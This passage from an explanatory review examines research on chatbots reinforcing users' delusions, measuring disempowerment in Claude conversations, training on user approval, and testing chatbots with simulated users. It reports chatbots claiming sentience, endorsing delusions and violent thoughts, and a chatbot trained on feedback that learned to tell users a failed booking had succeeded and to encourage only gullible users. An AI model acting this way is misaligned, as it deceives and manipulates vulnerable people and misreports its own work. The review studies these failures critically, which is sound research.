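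On average across participants, 21.2 per cent of the chatbot's messages claimed or implied that it was sentient, and 15.5 per cent of the user's messages endorsed a delusion. The first figure is more reliable, because people who checked Gemini's labels confirmed 13 of the 14 messages it had labelled as sentience claims but only 8 of the 12 it had labelled as users' delusions.

The finding that chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases is more alarming but even less reliable. People confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages that Gemini had labelled as encouraging violence, and the paper elsewhere gives the rate as 17 per cent. It also reports in one place that all 19 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 did. The lower figure may count only participants with at least five such messages, of whom the appendix reports 15. The project page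 for the published version also gives 15.

The chatbots' claims of sentience are relevant to manipulation whether or not they changed anyone's beliefs. A chatbot that tells a user "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul" is expressing feelings it has no grounds to claim. In another log, a user discussing AI sentience tried to check a belief by bringing the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted what it had said. The chatbot put deceptive pressure on the user by dismissing this evidence and persuading them that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

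### Why counting what comes next is not enough

Moore and colleagues also looked at what followed each kind of message. They report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages. Chatbots' expressions of romantic interest made up about 11.5 per cent of all messages, which by the paper's method gives a 31 per cent chance of at least one in any three messages. The 7.4 must be a ratio of odds, because multiplying a 31 per cent probability by 7.4 would give over 200 per cent. Applied to the odds, it raises the chance to about 77 per cent, or two and a half times the baseline.

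Even the smaller figure doesn't show that users started the romance. The baseline covers every conversation in the logs, including those about work or mathematics. Users mostly declare love in conversations that are already romantic, where the chatbot may have declared it first.

The same difficulty affects the finding that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point. Romance may keep people talking, or it may develop in conversations that people already want to continue. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers have to account for what both parties said earlier.

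### Granger causality and the four pathways

The economist Clive Granger proposed a way to do this in 1969. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if knowing the past of both predicts the second series better than knowing its own past alone. Despite the name, this is a test of prediction and doesn't show that one series causes the other. A falling barometer Granger-causes rain because it improves the forecast even if you already know how much it rained all week, but holding the needle still won't stop the rain.

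Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, applied the idea to the same 19 people's logs. They asked whether a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones, once the user's own earlier messages are taken into account. They distinguished four pathways:

- from user to chatbot, which they call mirroring
- from chatbot to user, or reinforcement
- from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones, or entrenchment
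- from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones, or self-consistency

In their model, every delusional message gives a push along two pathways, one to the other party and one to the sender's own later messages. The push fades with each turn, and pushes from several messages add up. For a user's message, the equation is

log-odds of a delusion = *a* + *b* × *C* + *d* × *U*

where *C* is the faded total of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and *U* is the faded total of the user's own. The numbers *b* and *d* are the strengths of the two pathways, and *a* sets the baseline for that person. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

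Each faded total follows the rule

new total = *r* × (old total + number of new delusional messages)

where *r* is the fraction that survives one turn. The totals return to zero when a new conversation begins. Mehta and colleagues report how fast each pathway fades as a half-life, the number of turns it takes for half of the influence to disappear. They count only the turns of the party being influenced.

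| Pathway | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

To test whether the model needed the chatbot-to-user pathway, the researchers removed it and fitted the model again. In this one-way version, users influence chatbots but not the reverse. The two-way version fitted the data far better. The χ² statistic was 2,988, when about 8 would have been statistically significant. The test had 3 degrees of freedom, one for each parameter that the one-way model lacks (the pathway's average strength, its variation between people and its rate of fading).

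If the model's assumptions hold, such a large χ² rules out chance, but it does not mean that the influence is large. With about 181,000 user messages, even a slight improvement in prediction produces a very large χ². The probability that the two-way model assigned to each message's actual label was, on average, about 0.8 per cent higher than the one-way model's.

### How one message's influence fades

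The strength of 5.68 for users' influence is more than four times the figure for chatbots, but this overstates the difference because the influence fades once before it first acts. With a half-life of 0.46 turns, only 22 per cent of it survives each turn. A user's delusional message therefore adds about 1.25 to the log-odds of the chatbot's next reply, 0.28 to the one after and 0.06 to the third. From chatbot to user, 42 per cent survives each turn, so the additions are 0.53, 0.22 and 0.09. The chatbot's influence starts out weaker but is larger than the user's by the third turn, when both are tiny.

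The table below converts these additions into probabilities, using the model's average baselines. Each row follows a single delusional message along one pathway and ignores everything else in the conversation.

| Pathway | Baseline chance of a delusion | Next message | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 7.1% | 21.2% | 9.2% | 7.5% |
| Chatbot to user | 4.8% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
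| User to user | 4.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 7.1% | 16.6% | 13.7% | 11.8% |

A user's delusional message triples the chance that the chatbot's next reply is delusional, but this effect nearly disappears two replies later. If that reply endorses the delusion, though, the chatbot becomes more likely to endorse it again for several turns. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after someone sets it in motion. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's own earlier messages had raised the odds of a delusion more than sevenfold.

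An obvious explanation for this is that a language model produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and tends to continue in the same way. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether they avoid endorsing one.

In the last column of the earlier table, the chatbots' average influence on users (0.38) is higher than the users' average influence on chatbots (0.24), but the margins of error overlap, so the order could be due to chance. The averages also depend on how often each party sent delusional messages. One delusional message from a user shifts the chatbot's log-odds by a total of about 1.6 over all later turns, while one from a chatbot shifts the user's by about 0.9. The chatbots' average was still higher because they endorsed delusions in 28.6 per cent of their messages,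 compared with 15.3 per cent for users. Lewontin's warning about shares applies here too, since a chatbot that endorsed delusions half as often would have had a much lower average, even if each message swayed users just as much.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could produce the same pattern without any influence. The topic of conversation is a likely candidate. Imagine a user who spends half their messages on a theory of cosmic consciousness and half on cooking. In the cosmic conversations, 60 per cent of each party's messages are delusional, compared with 5 per cent in the cooking ones, though neither party influences the other.

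Now suppose that the user's last message was not delusional. The chance that their next one will be is about 13 per cent if the chatbot's last message wasn't delusional either, and 51 per cent if it was. The chance is higher only because a delusional message from the chatbot indicates that the topic is probably cosmic consciousness. The real model also uses messages from further back, which would remove some of this false influence. It allows for differences between people in how often they write delusional messages, but not for differences between one person's conversations, so a change of topic can still look like influence along any of the four pathways.

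The user's state of mind could have the same effect. The labels record what people wrote, which may not be what they believed. Someone who is already convinced may only write "go on", while the chatbot spells the theory out. The chatbot's message then predicts the user's next delusional statement because it is a better record of what the user already thought. An illness that is getting worse for other reasons could also make both the user's and the chatbot's messages more delusional. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose mania was due to drugs, although the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

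The sampling may also have exaggerated the chatbots' influence. The participants had all reported harm or come to attention because of it, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Someone whose chatbot praised a wild theory for a week, but who then dismissed it, would not be in the data. One participant also supplied 31 per cent of the messages, although the model allows the strength of each pathway to vary from person to person.

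The labelling method could also link neighbouring labels even where neither party had influenced the other, a problem Mehta and colleagues do not list among their limitations. Gemini labelled each message with the three preceding ones in view. Suppose a chatbot writes that the user has discovered a new law of nature, and the user replies, "Yes, let's keep going." Gemini may label the reply a delusion because of the message before it, but label the same words harmless after a recipe. Gemini was instructed to use earlier messages only to clarify meaning, but when a reply is ambiguous, they can still affect its label.

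This problem would mostly affect the pathways between user and chatbot, because nearly all of their influence falls within the next two turns, about as far as the three-message window reaches. It is less likely to explain the chatbot's influence on itself, which lasts well beyond the window. Researchers could check by relabelling a sample of messages without any context, then fitting the model to the new labels.

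The chatbots' self-consistency is therefore the best supported finding, though persistent topics probably inflate it. Researchers can test it directly by giving a chatbot the same conversation with and without its earlier delusional replies. Evidence from outside these logs, such as the conspiracy theory experiment by Costello and colleagues, makes it plausible that chatbots influence users. But the participants in that experiment started out unsure and were not in the middle of a mental health crisis. The numbers 1.25 and 0.38 are better read as measures of how closely users' messages tracked the chatbots' messages than of how much the chatbots influenced users.

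### Do chatbots cause delusions or colour them?

People have built new technology into their delusions for at least a century. In 1919, the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, sometimes through invisible wires connected to the bed. Later patients believed that radio or television broadcasts contained messages meant for them. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes more recent patients who believe that the government has hacked their phones or that their lives are reality shows.

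In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) see delusions involving chatbots, or "AI psychosis", as the latest form of a familiar illness. In the strongest version of this view, the technology shapes the content of a delusion without causing it, and the person would have become ill anyway. Carlbring and Andersson do not go quite that far. They point out that chatbots, unlike books and films, converse with people, and they think a chatbot's tendency to agree may increase the risk.

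In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) give a central role to how users and chatbots influence each other. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They propose that a user looks for support for an existing belief, a sycophantic chatbot provides it, and the user returns with a stronger version that shapes the chatbot's next reply. They found this two-way pattern in 300 conversations, all with simulated users. They call many aspects of their proposal speculative and do not know how common such loops are.

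Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, accept the comparison with folie à deux only as a metaphor. In the classic condition, a dominant person passes an existing delusion to someone else. A chatbot has no beliefs to pass on, and in the cases they review, user and chatbot seem to build the delusion together. Dohnány and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand when they write about chatbots, so the two papers disagree more about terminology than about what happens in the conversations. Augustin and colleagues also distinguish cases in which a chatbot worsens an existing illness from those in which new delusions emerge in previously healthy people.

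"Cause" can also mean several things. Suppose a man stops sleeping and becomes convinced that his chatbot is a trapped, conscious being. Without the chatbot, he might have stayed well, had a strange idea for a week and dropped it when his sister laughed, or become just as ill but believed that the television was speaking to him. In the last case the chatbot changed only the content of the delusion, but that can still matter a great deal. One of the 19 participants believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and that they had to kill its employees. A delusion about television would have endangered different people or no one.

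Researchers can seldom tell from an individual case which of these would have happened. Augustin and colleagues cite the first published clinical case of new psychosis associated with a chatbot, in which the patient relapsed after returning to the chatbot. The patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which could have caused a relapse on its own. They conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

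Medical records cover more people, but they also can't separate a chatbot's effect from what patients bring. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found that interactions with AI that worsened psychosis were most common among patients in their first episode. This fits the idea that chatbots amplify an emerging illness, but these patients may also be younger and use chatbots more, or their doctors may be more likely to ask what has changed in their lives.

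Better evidence would come from comparing these users with people who spent as many hours discussing similar ideas with a chatbot and did not become delusional, though nobody knows how many such people there are. If the chatbots had endorsed those people's ideas just as often, the difference in outcome would probably come from the users or their circumstances. If the chatbots had challenged them more, the chatbots' behaviour would be a more likely cause, although chatbots may also challenge users more when the users welcome it.

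## Classifying 1.5 million Claude conversations

Logs from people who reported harm can't show how common such conversations are. Anthropic can estimate this for its own chatbot, Claude, by sampling conversations at random. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to screen and rate about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The models rated fewer than one conversation in a thousand as one where Claude might severely distort the user's beliefs. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with this kind of risk, and developers can use such approval to train chatbots.

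### What the models rated

Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, press them to put the economy above wildlife when they otherwise wouldn't, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

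Two Claude models classified the conversations, and no researcher read them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as routine coding help, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It separately rated four "amplifying factors", which describe the user's state or attitude to Claude. The researchers expected these to make harm more likely without being harmful themselves. The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the paper.

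| What Opus rated | What a severe case looks like | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
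| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | The user can't get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | The user submits to Claude's wisdom completely | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild potential for each kind of distortion was much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

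These rates are less certain than the size of the sample suggests. To check Opus, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. That is reasonable agreement, but severe cases are so rare that even a few errors matter. The 1-in-1,300 rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1 per cent of those that Opus rated. If Opus had wrongly rated 1 per cent of ordinary conversations severe, it would have produced nearly the same figure with no real cases. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. Haiku's mistakes could also make the rates too low. In a separate test, it discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion.

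When Opus flagged conversations for users treating Claude as an authority, it often mistakenly included ones where users did the reverse and ordered Claude to call them "Master".

### Potential harm and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for disempowerment to a doctor's power over a patient. A doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, but whether this harms the patient depends on how the doctor behaves. The researchers mostly measured potential because they could seldom tell a user's real values from a transcript.

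Where the potential was at least moderate, Opus also looked for signs of actual harm, which the paper calls actualised disempowerment. For beliefs, it looked for signs that the user had adopted a false belief, such as the remark "you've opened my eyes". For actions, the user had to regret something they had done because of Claude. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and later said things like "it wasn't me".

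Opus found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, and no distorted value judgements. For beliefs, conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion were about ten times as common as those with signs of actual distortion. For actions, they were about fifty times as common. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates of distortion are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never tell Claude, and people with a false belief don't know it is false.

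But these figures may also overstate Claude's effect, because a single transcript doesn't show what the user believed beforehand. Suppose a woman tells Claude that her colleagues are spying on her, Claude agrees, and she replies that the puzzle pieces are fitting together. She may have been sure of the spying for years and about to confront them anyway. The persuasion experiments avoided this problem by recording people's beliefs before the conversation.

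### Rating two parties from one text

The potential for distortion generally rose with the severity of each amplifying factor. The share of risky conversations that showed signs of actual harm also tended to rise with severity, especially for attachment to Claude and treating it as an authority. This would make sense if harm usually requires both a susceptible user and a chatbot that goes along with them.

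However, the scales themselves partly produce this pattern. The instructions for rating belief distortion as severe include the condition that the user rarely or never pushes back. If Claude confirms the same conspiracy theory to two people, and one argues while the other thanks it, the second conversation can get a higher rating for the same replies. The scales for value judgements and actions depend even more on the user, as the table shows. A single sentence from the user, such as "I trust your judgement over mine", may raise both the rating for distorted value judgements and the rating for treating Claude as an authority.

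The ratings of potential therefore don't measure Claude's behaviour alone, and the link between these ratings and the amplifying factors can't show how much the user and Claude each contributed. Researchers could reduce the overlap by rating vulnerability from only the user's opening message and rating Claude's replies separately.

Anthropic nonetheless writes that "users are not being passively manipulated". It says people voluntarily give up their judgement by asking questions like "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and that Claude obliges. These questions are good evidence that many users wanted Claude's opinion, but Claude could still have answered yes to "am I wrong?", or pointed out that it had heard only one side. A user may also have learned from earlier conversations to ask for reassurance, but the researchers could not connect those conversations to later ones.

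The claim about how users behave also rests on weaker evidence than the overall rates. Claude wrote short descriptions of the conversations, a program grouped similar ones, and Claude summarised each group and judged what its users were doing. Anthropic later renamed this tool, and its advice on reading the results, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), warns that these summaries tend to "assume the worst" and do not precisely measure how often something happens. The tool's published accuracy figures come from summaries of conversation topics, not from judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotions.

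### A company studying its own product

Anthropic sells the chatbot, built the models that rated it and controls access to the conversations. It has an interest in finding that problems are rare and that users help to cause them. But two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with universities or research groups outside the company, the researchers published their rating instructions, and several findings are unflattering.

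Outside researchers have begun to use the same data. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each designed their own study of about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. In the Oxford group's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back more when it refused or disagreed.

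This helps with the conflict of interest but doesn't settle cause and effect. Warm replies may cheer people up, or people who are already cheerful may get warmer replies. The outside groups also received only Claude's summaries and totals, so they could not check its judgements against the original conversations.

### Conversations that people rated highly

Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80 per cent of the ratings were positive. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions.

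Users may have been more satisfied with the flagged conversations because people like having their views confirmed, as some of the sycophancy experiments found. But the scale used to rate potential distortion could produce the same result. People who distrust what Claude tells them are probably more likely both to argue with it and to press thumbs-down. Arguing lowers the distortion rating, so the flagged conversations would contain a larger share of satisfied users even if nobody liked the distortion itself. The researchers also didn't know how the same people would have rated a more challenging reply.

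Anthropic reports that the pattern reversed when people seemed to have acted on Claude's advice, except where they had adopted false beliefs. This too follows partly from the definitions. Conversations counted as actual distortion of actions only if the user expressed regret, so we would expect low ratings. But someone who has adopted a false belief and tells Claude that it has opened their eyes is likely to press thumbs-up.

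The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during the period, most sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before, but the rise was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause. It may partly reflect a change in which conversations people chose to rate. For example, if 5 of 100 rated conversations are flagged and 40 others are complaints about failed tasks, a better model that halves the complaints would raise the flagged share from 5 to 6.25 per cent with no new flagged conversations. Positive ratings rose from 76 to 84 per cent over the period, which fits this explanation. The flagged share also rose within high-risk topics such as mental health, so a shift between topics can't explain the whole increase, but the people giving feedback on those topics may have changed.

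### How approval becomes behaviour

Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and gives those replies higher rewards. Something users bring to a conversation, such as a wish to hear that they are right, can therefore shape how the chatbot replies to later users.

Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations chosen as likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the best from samples of different sizes. If it tended to rate disempowering replies higher, their share of its picks should have risen with sample size, but the share hardly changed. The model sometimes picked a disempowering reply, but had no strong tendency for or against them. Training with it would therefore probably not have made Claude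 much more disempowering in such conversations, but would not have corrected the problem either.

Stronger effects can appear when developers directly reward a chatbot for winning users' approval. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had language models play users who gave a chatbot thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and repeatedly trained the chatbot on this feedback. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. The simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

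In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Only 2 per cent of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or overdependent on it. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice.

Training on user approval favours chatbots that encourage only the users who want encouragement. Suppose that 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 only of sensible advice. A chatbot that encourages everyone gets 2 approvals, one that gives everyone sensible advice gets 98, and one that gives each user the response they approve of gets all 100.

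This matters for deciding what caused a change in a user. If a chatbot has learned from gullible people to treat users like them differently, and only those users come to harm, their gullibility and the chatbot's manipulation were both necessary. A researcher might blame gullibility alone because everybody had used the same chatbot.

Filtering out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Its written reasoning sometimes described deceiving users for their own good. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, so it may not be evidence of intent.

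The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers built the exploitable feedback into the simulation. The results show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it.

### Approval from real users

Companies have since trained chatbots on approval from the public. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably amplified the problem. Small trials before the launch had suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI made several other changes in the same update, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

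An experiment at Meta comes closer to doing so. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to a prediction of whether users would react with a heart, and randomly assigned users to them. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more hearts than the version with no weight on them. It also became more "positive and bubbly", while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers pushed this training too far, the model repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often used hearts to end a conversation.

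Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, often in conversations that involved bonding with the AI. A small group of users who wanted a bond may therefore have strongly influenced how the chatbot talked to everyone else. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the product, so hearts also linked users' feelings to a commercial reward. They did not measure whether the more effusive versions increased attachment or changed anyone's beliefs.

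More recent work suggests that people's preference for agreement depends on who is asked and about what. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot replies. They calculated how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. The last column covers cases where the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships.

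| Who chose between replies | All claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing the part of users (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Most of these preferences are weak, and agreement is often appropriate because many users are right. But people on the public website strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. The three collections contain different conversations, so differences between the people choosing may not fully explain the gap. Still, the website's visitors are the group most like the people who press thumbs-up in an app, and developers who want to avoid rewarding flattery have reason to be wary of these visitors' votes.

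A chatbot can also adapt to its user without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. If Claude adapts similarly, the link between users' vulnerability and distorted beliefs may come partly from Claude responding differently to people who reveal that they are vulnerable.

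## Testing a chatbot separately from its users

Researchers can test whether a chatbot treats vulnerable people differently by giving several chatbots the same simulated users. If one chatbot says it would be lost without the user and another does not, the user can't be the reason for the difference.

A fixed script gives the cleanest comparison, but its lines can't change in response to the chatbot. If the fourth line thanks the chatbot for being kind just after a curt reply, the conversation stops making sense. A language model playing the user can respond to the chatbot's replies, so two chatbots soon receive different messages. But the simulated user's instructions stay the same, so any difference between the conversations must have started with the chatbots or with chance.

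Developers could run such tests before releasing a model, instead of exposing people to conversations that might harm them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are working towards this, according to Lindahl's *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (2026).

### A grid of chatbots and users

The most informative version is a crossed design, in which every chatbot talks to every type of user. The invented figures below give the percentage of conversations in which each chatbot manipulates the user. The last column assumes that 90 per cent of real users are neutral, 9 per cent want closeness and 1 per cent are becoming manic.

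| | Neutral user | User who wants closeness | User becoming manic | Plain average | Average across real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Chatbot B | 2 | 46 | 12 | 20 | 6.1 |
| Chatbot C | 1 | 1 | 58 | 20 | 1.6 |

Chatbot A manipulates all users equally, so their needs don't explain its behavior. Chatbot B mainly mirrors needy users. When a user declares love, it declares love back and claims to suffer when they are apart. Chatbot C hardly ever responds to the same declarations that way, so Chatbot B's behavior depends on both the user's wish for closeness and the chatbot's tendency to exploit it.

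The plain average doesn't distinguish the three chatbots. The average across real users makes Chatbot C look safest, but if a million people each had one conversation with it, it would manipulate 5,800 of the 10,000 who were becoming manic. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about one such person. Researchers can solve this problem by testing each type of user equally often, provided they publish the results for each type as well as the average.

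In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots released in 2024 and 2025 with the same 30 kinds of simulated user. Each kind combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or becoming close to the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each kind of user three times with each chatbot, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another Claude model scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

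Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the chatbots tested. It averaged 1.02, and its scores were close to the minimum with every type of user. GPT-5 averaged 3.02, and its behaviour depended more on who the user was. Grok 4 had the highest average. Chatbots generally behaved worst with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania. They behaved best with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, unless those users wanted closeness or help with a risky plan. Chatbots gave less concerning replies to simulated users who had the same aims but no mental health problem.

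These scores are evidence of how far each type of simulated user can push a chatbot. They don't show how often real people receive such replies, because the simulated users had instructions to plan messages that would probably make the chatbot fail, and each conversation stopped once it had.

### The tested chatbot and the one people use

Spiral-Bench, a test by the researcher Sam Paech, compares chatbots using one type of simulated user. The language model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns, and GPT-5 grades the replies for behaviours such as pushing back or reinforcing a delusion. The Decoder reported in 2025 that, in the first results, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points, while a version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 22.4.

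GPT-5 was therefore grading its own replies as well as those of other models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) also had people grade replies. They used 14 of the Spiral-Bench openings to compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which lets other software use a model. Nearly all automated tests use the API, but most people use the website or the app. Research assistants pasted Kimi's messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded each reply.

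On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, after weighting for severity, though GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply. The main conclusions were the same whether people or GPT-5 did the grading, which makes it less likely that GPT-5's grading was biased in its own favour.

GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API, so API results were misleading for both models. The website may add written instructions or filters that the API lacks, in which case a tester who uses the API is testing a different product from the one on the website.

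Test results also go out of date. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues found roughly the reverse under the same model name. They take this as a sign that such results can become worthless within weeks. A more ordinary explanation is that the model had improved. OpenAI launched an updated version of ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, after working on these kinds of conversation, and the API may already have switched to it. In either case, a score is of little use without a date and a precise model version.

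### Four behaviours to test separately

A chatbot may handle one situation well and another badly, so at least four behaviours deserve their own scores.

The simplest test is to see what the chatbot does unprompted, with a user who wants a recipe and shows no interest in friendship. If it tells this user that it missed them, nothing in the user's messages explains why. The grid by Weilnhammer and colleagues doesn't quite test this, because even its healthy users sought things like closeness or reassurance. Developers can control unprompted warmth directly, as the Oxford and AISI team did with a steering vector.

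Researchers can also test how a chatbot responds to a bid for intimacy, such as "I love you". It can claim to love the user back, reply kindly without claiming feelings, or brush them off. OpenAI has an "Emotional Reliance" test, in which a language model checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that the October 2025 update raised compliance from 50 to 97 per cent. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*, GPT-5.2 scored higher in December 2025 than earlier versions had. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of its then 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

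A chatbot could pass a test like this by being cold to everyone, so testers need to score coldness too. Anthropic does something similar by measuring "wet blanket" replies, which are discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more of these replies.

Testers need to check separately whether a chatbot respects a user's stated wish to leave, because one that is otherwise restrained may still press the user to stay. The farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues used only short, casual chats. Testers could send the same goodbye after a practical conversation and after a romantic one to see whether an app puts more pressure on users who seem attached. They could also have the user ask for less affection or mention wanting to delete the app.

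The last behaviour is recovery after a bad reply. It matters because chatbots that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep doing so in the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed. Developers test recovery by giving a model an unfinished conversation containing bad replies, which the model treats as its own, and asking it to continue. Anthropic did this with conversations from older Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 36 per cent for the older Opus 4.1.

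OpenAI builds its hardest tests from cases that past models got wrong. It describes these tests as close to a "worst case" and separately measures how often problems occur in live use. Multiplying the failure rate on the hard tests by the number of ChatGPT users wouldn't give a sound estimate of how many people are affected, because few real conversations resemble the tests.

Weilnhammer and colleagues showed that correcting one reply can improve a chatbot's behaviour for several turns. They took conversations that had gone wrong, replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one, and let the same chatbot continue. Its behaviour over the next five turns was about 0.4 points less concerning than in an unedited copy of the conversation. Researchers could not have run this experiment on how a chatbot's earlier words affect its later ones using only logs from real users.

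### Simulated users reflect their authors' theories

A simulated user's behavior reflects its author's assumptions about how such a person would behave, along with those built into the model playing the part. If the author thinks lonely people become attached to chatbots, the simulated lonely user will probably become attached to one, and the test will seem to confirm the theory.

In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) simulated 23,400 conversations. They gave the user one of 13 characteristics or none, and made the chatbot neutral, sycophantic or supportive of the user's independence. They then measured how often the user's messages treated the chatbot as having a mind, for instance by asking "What do you think?"

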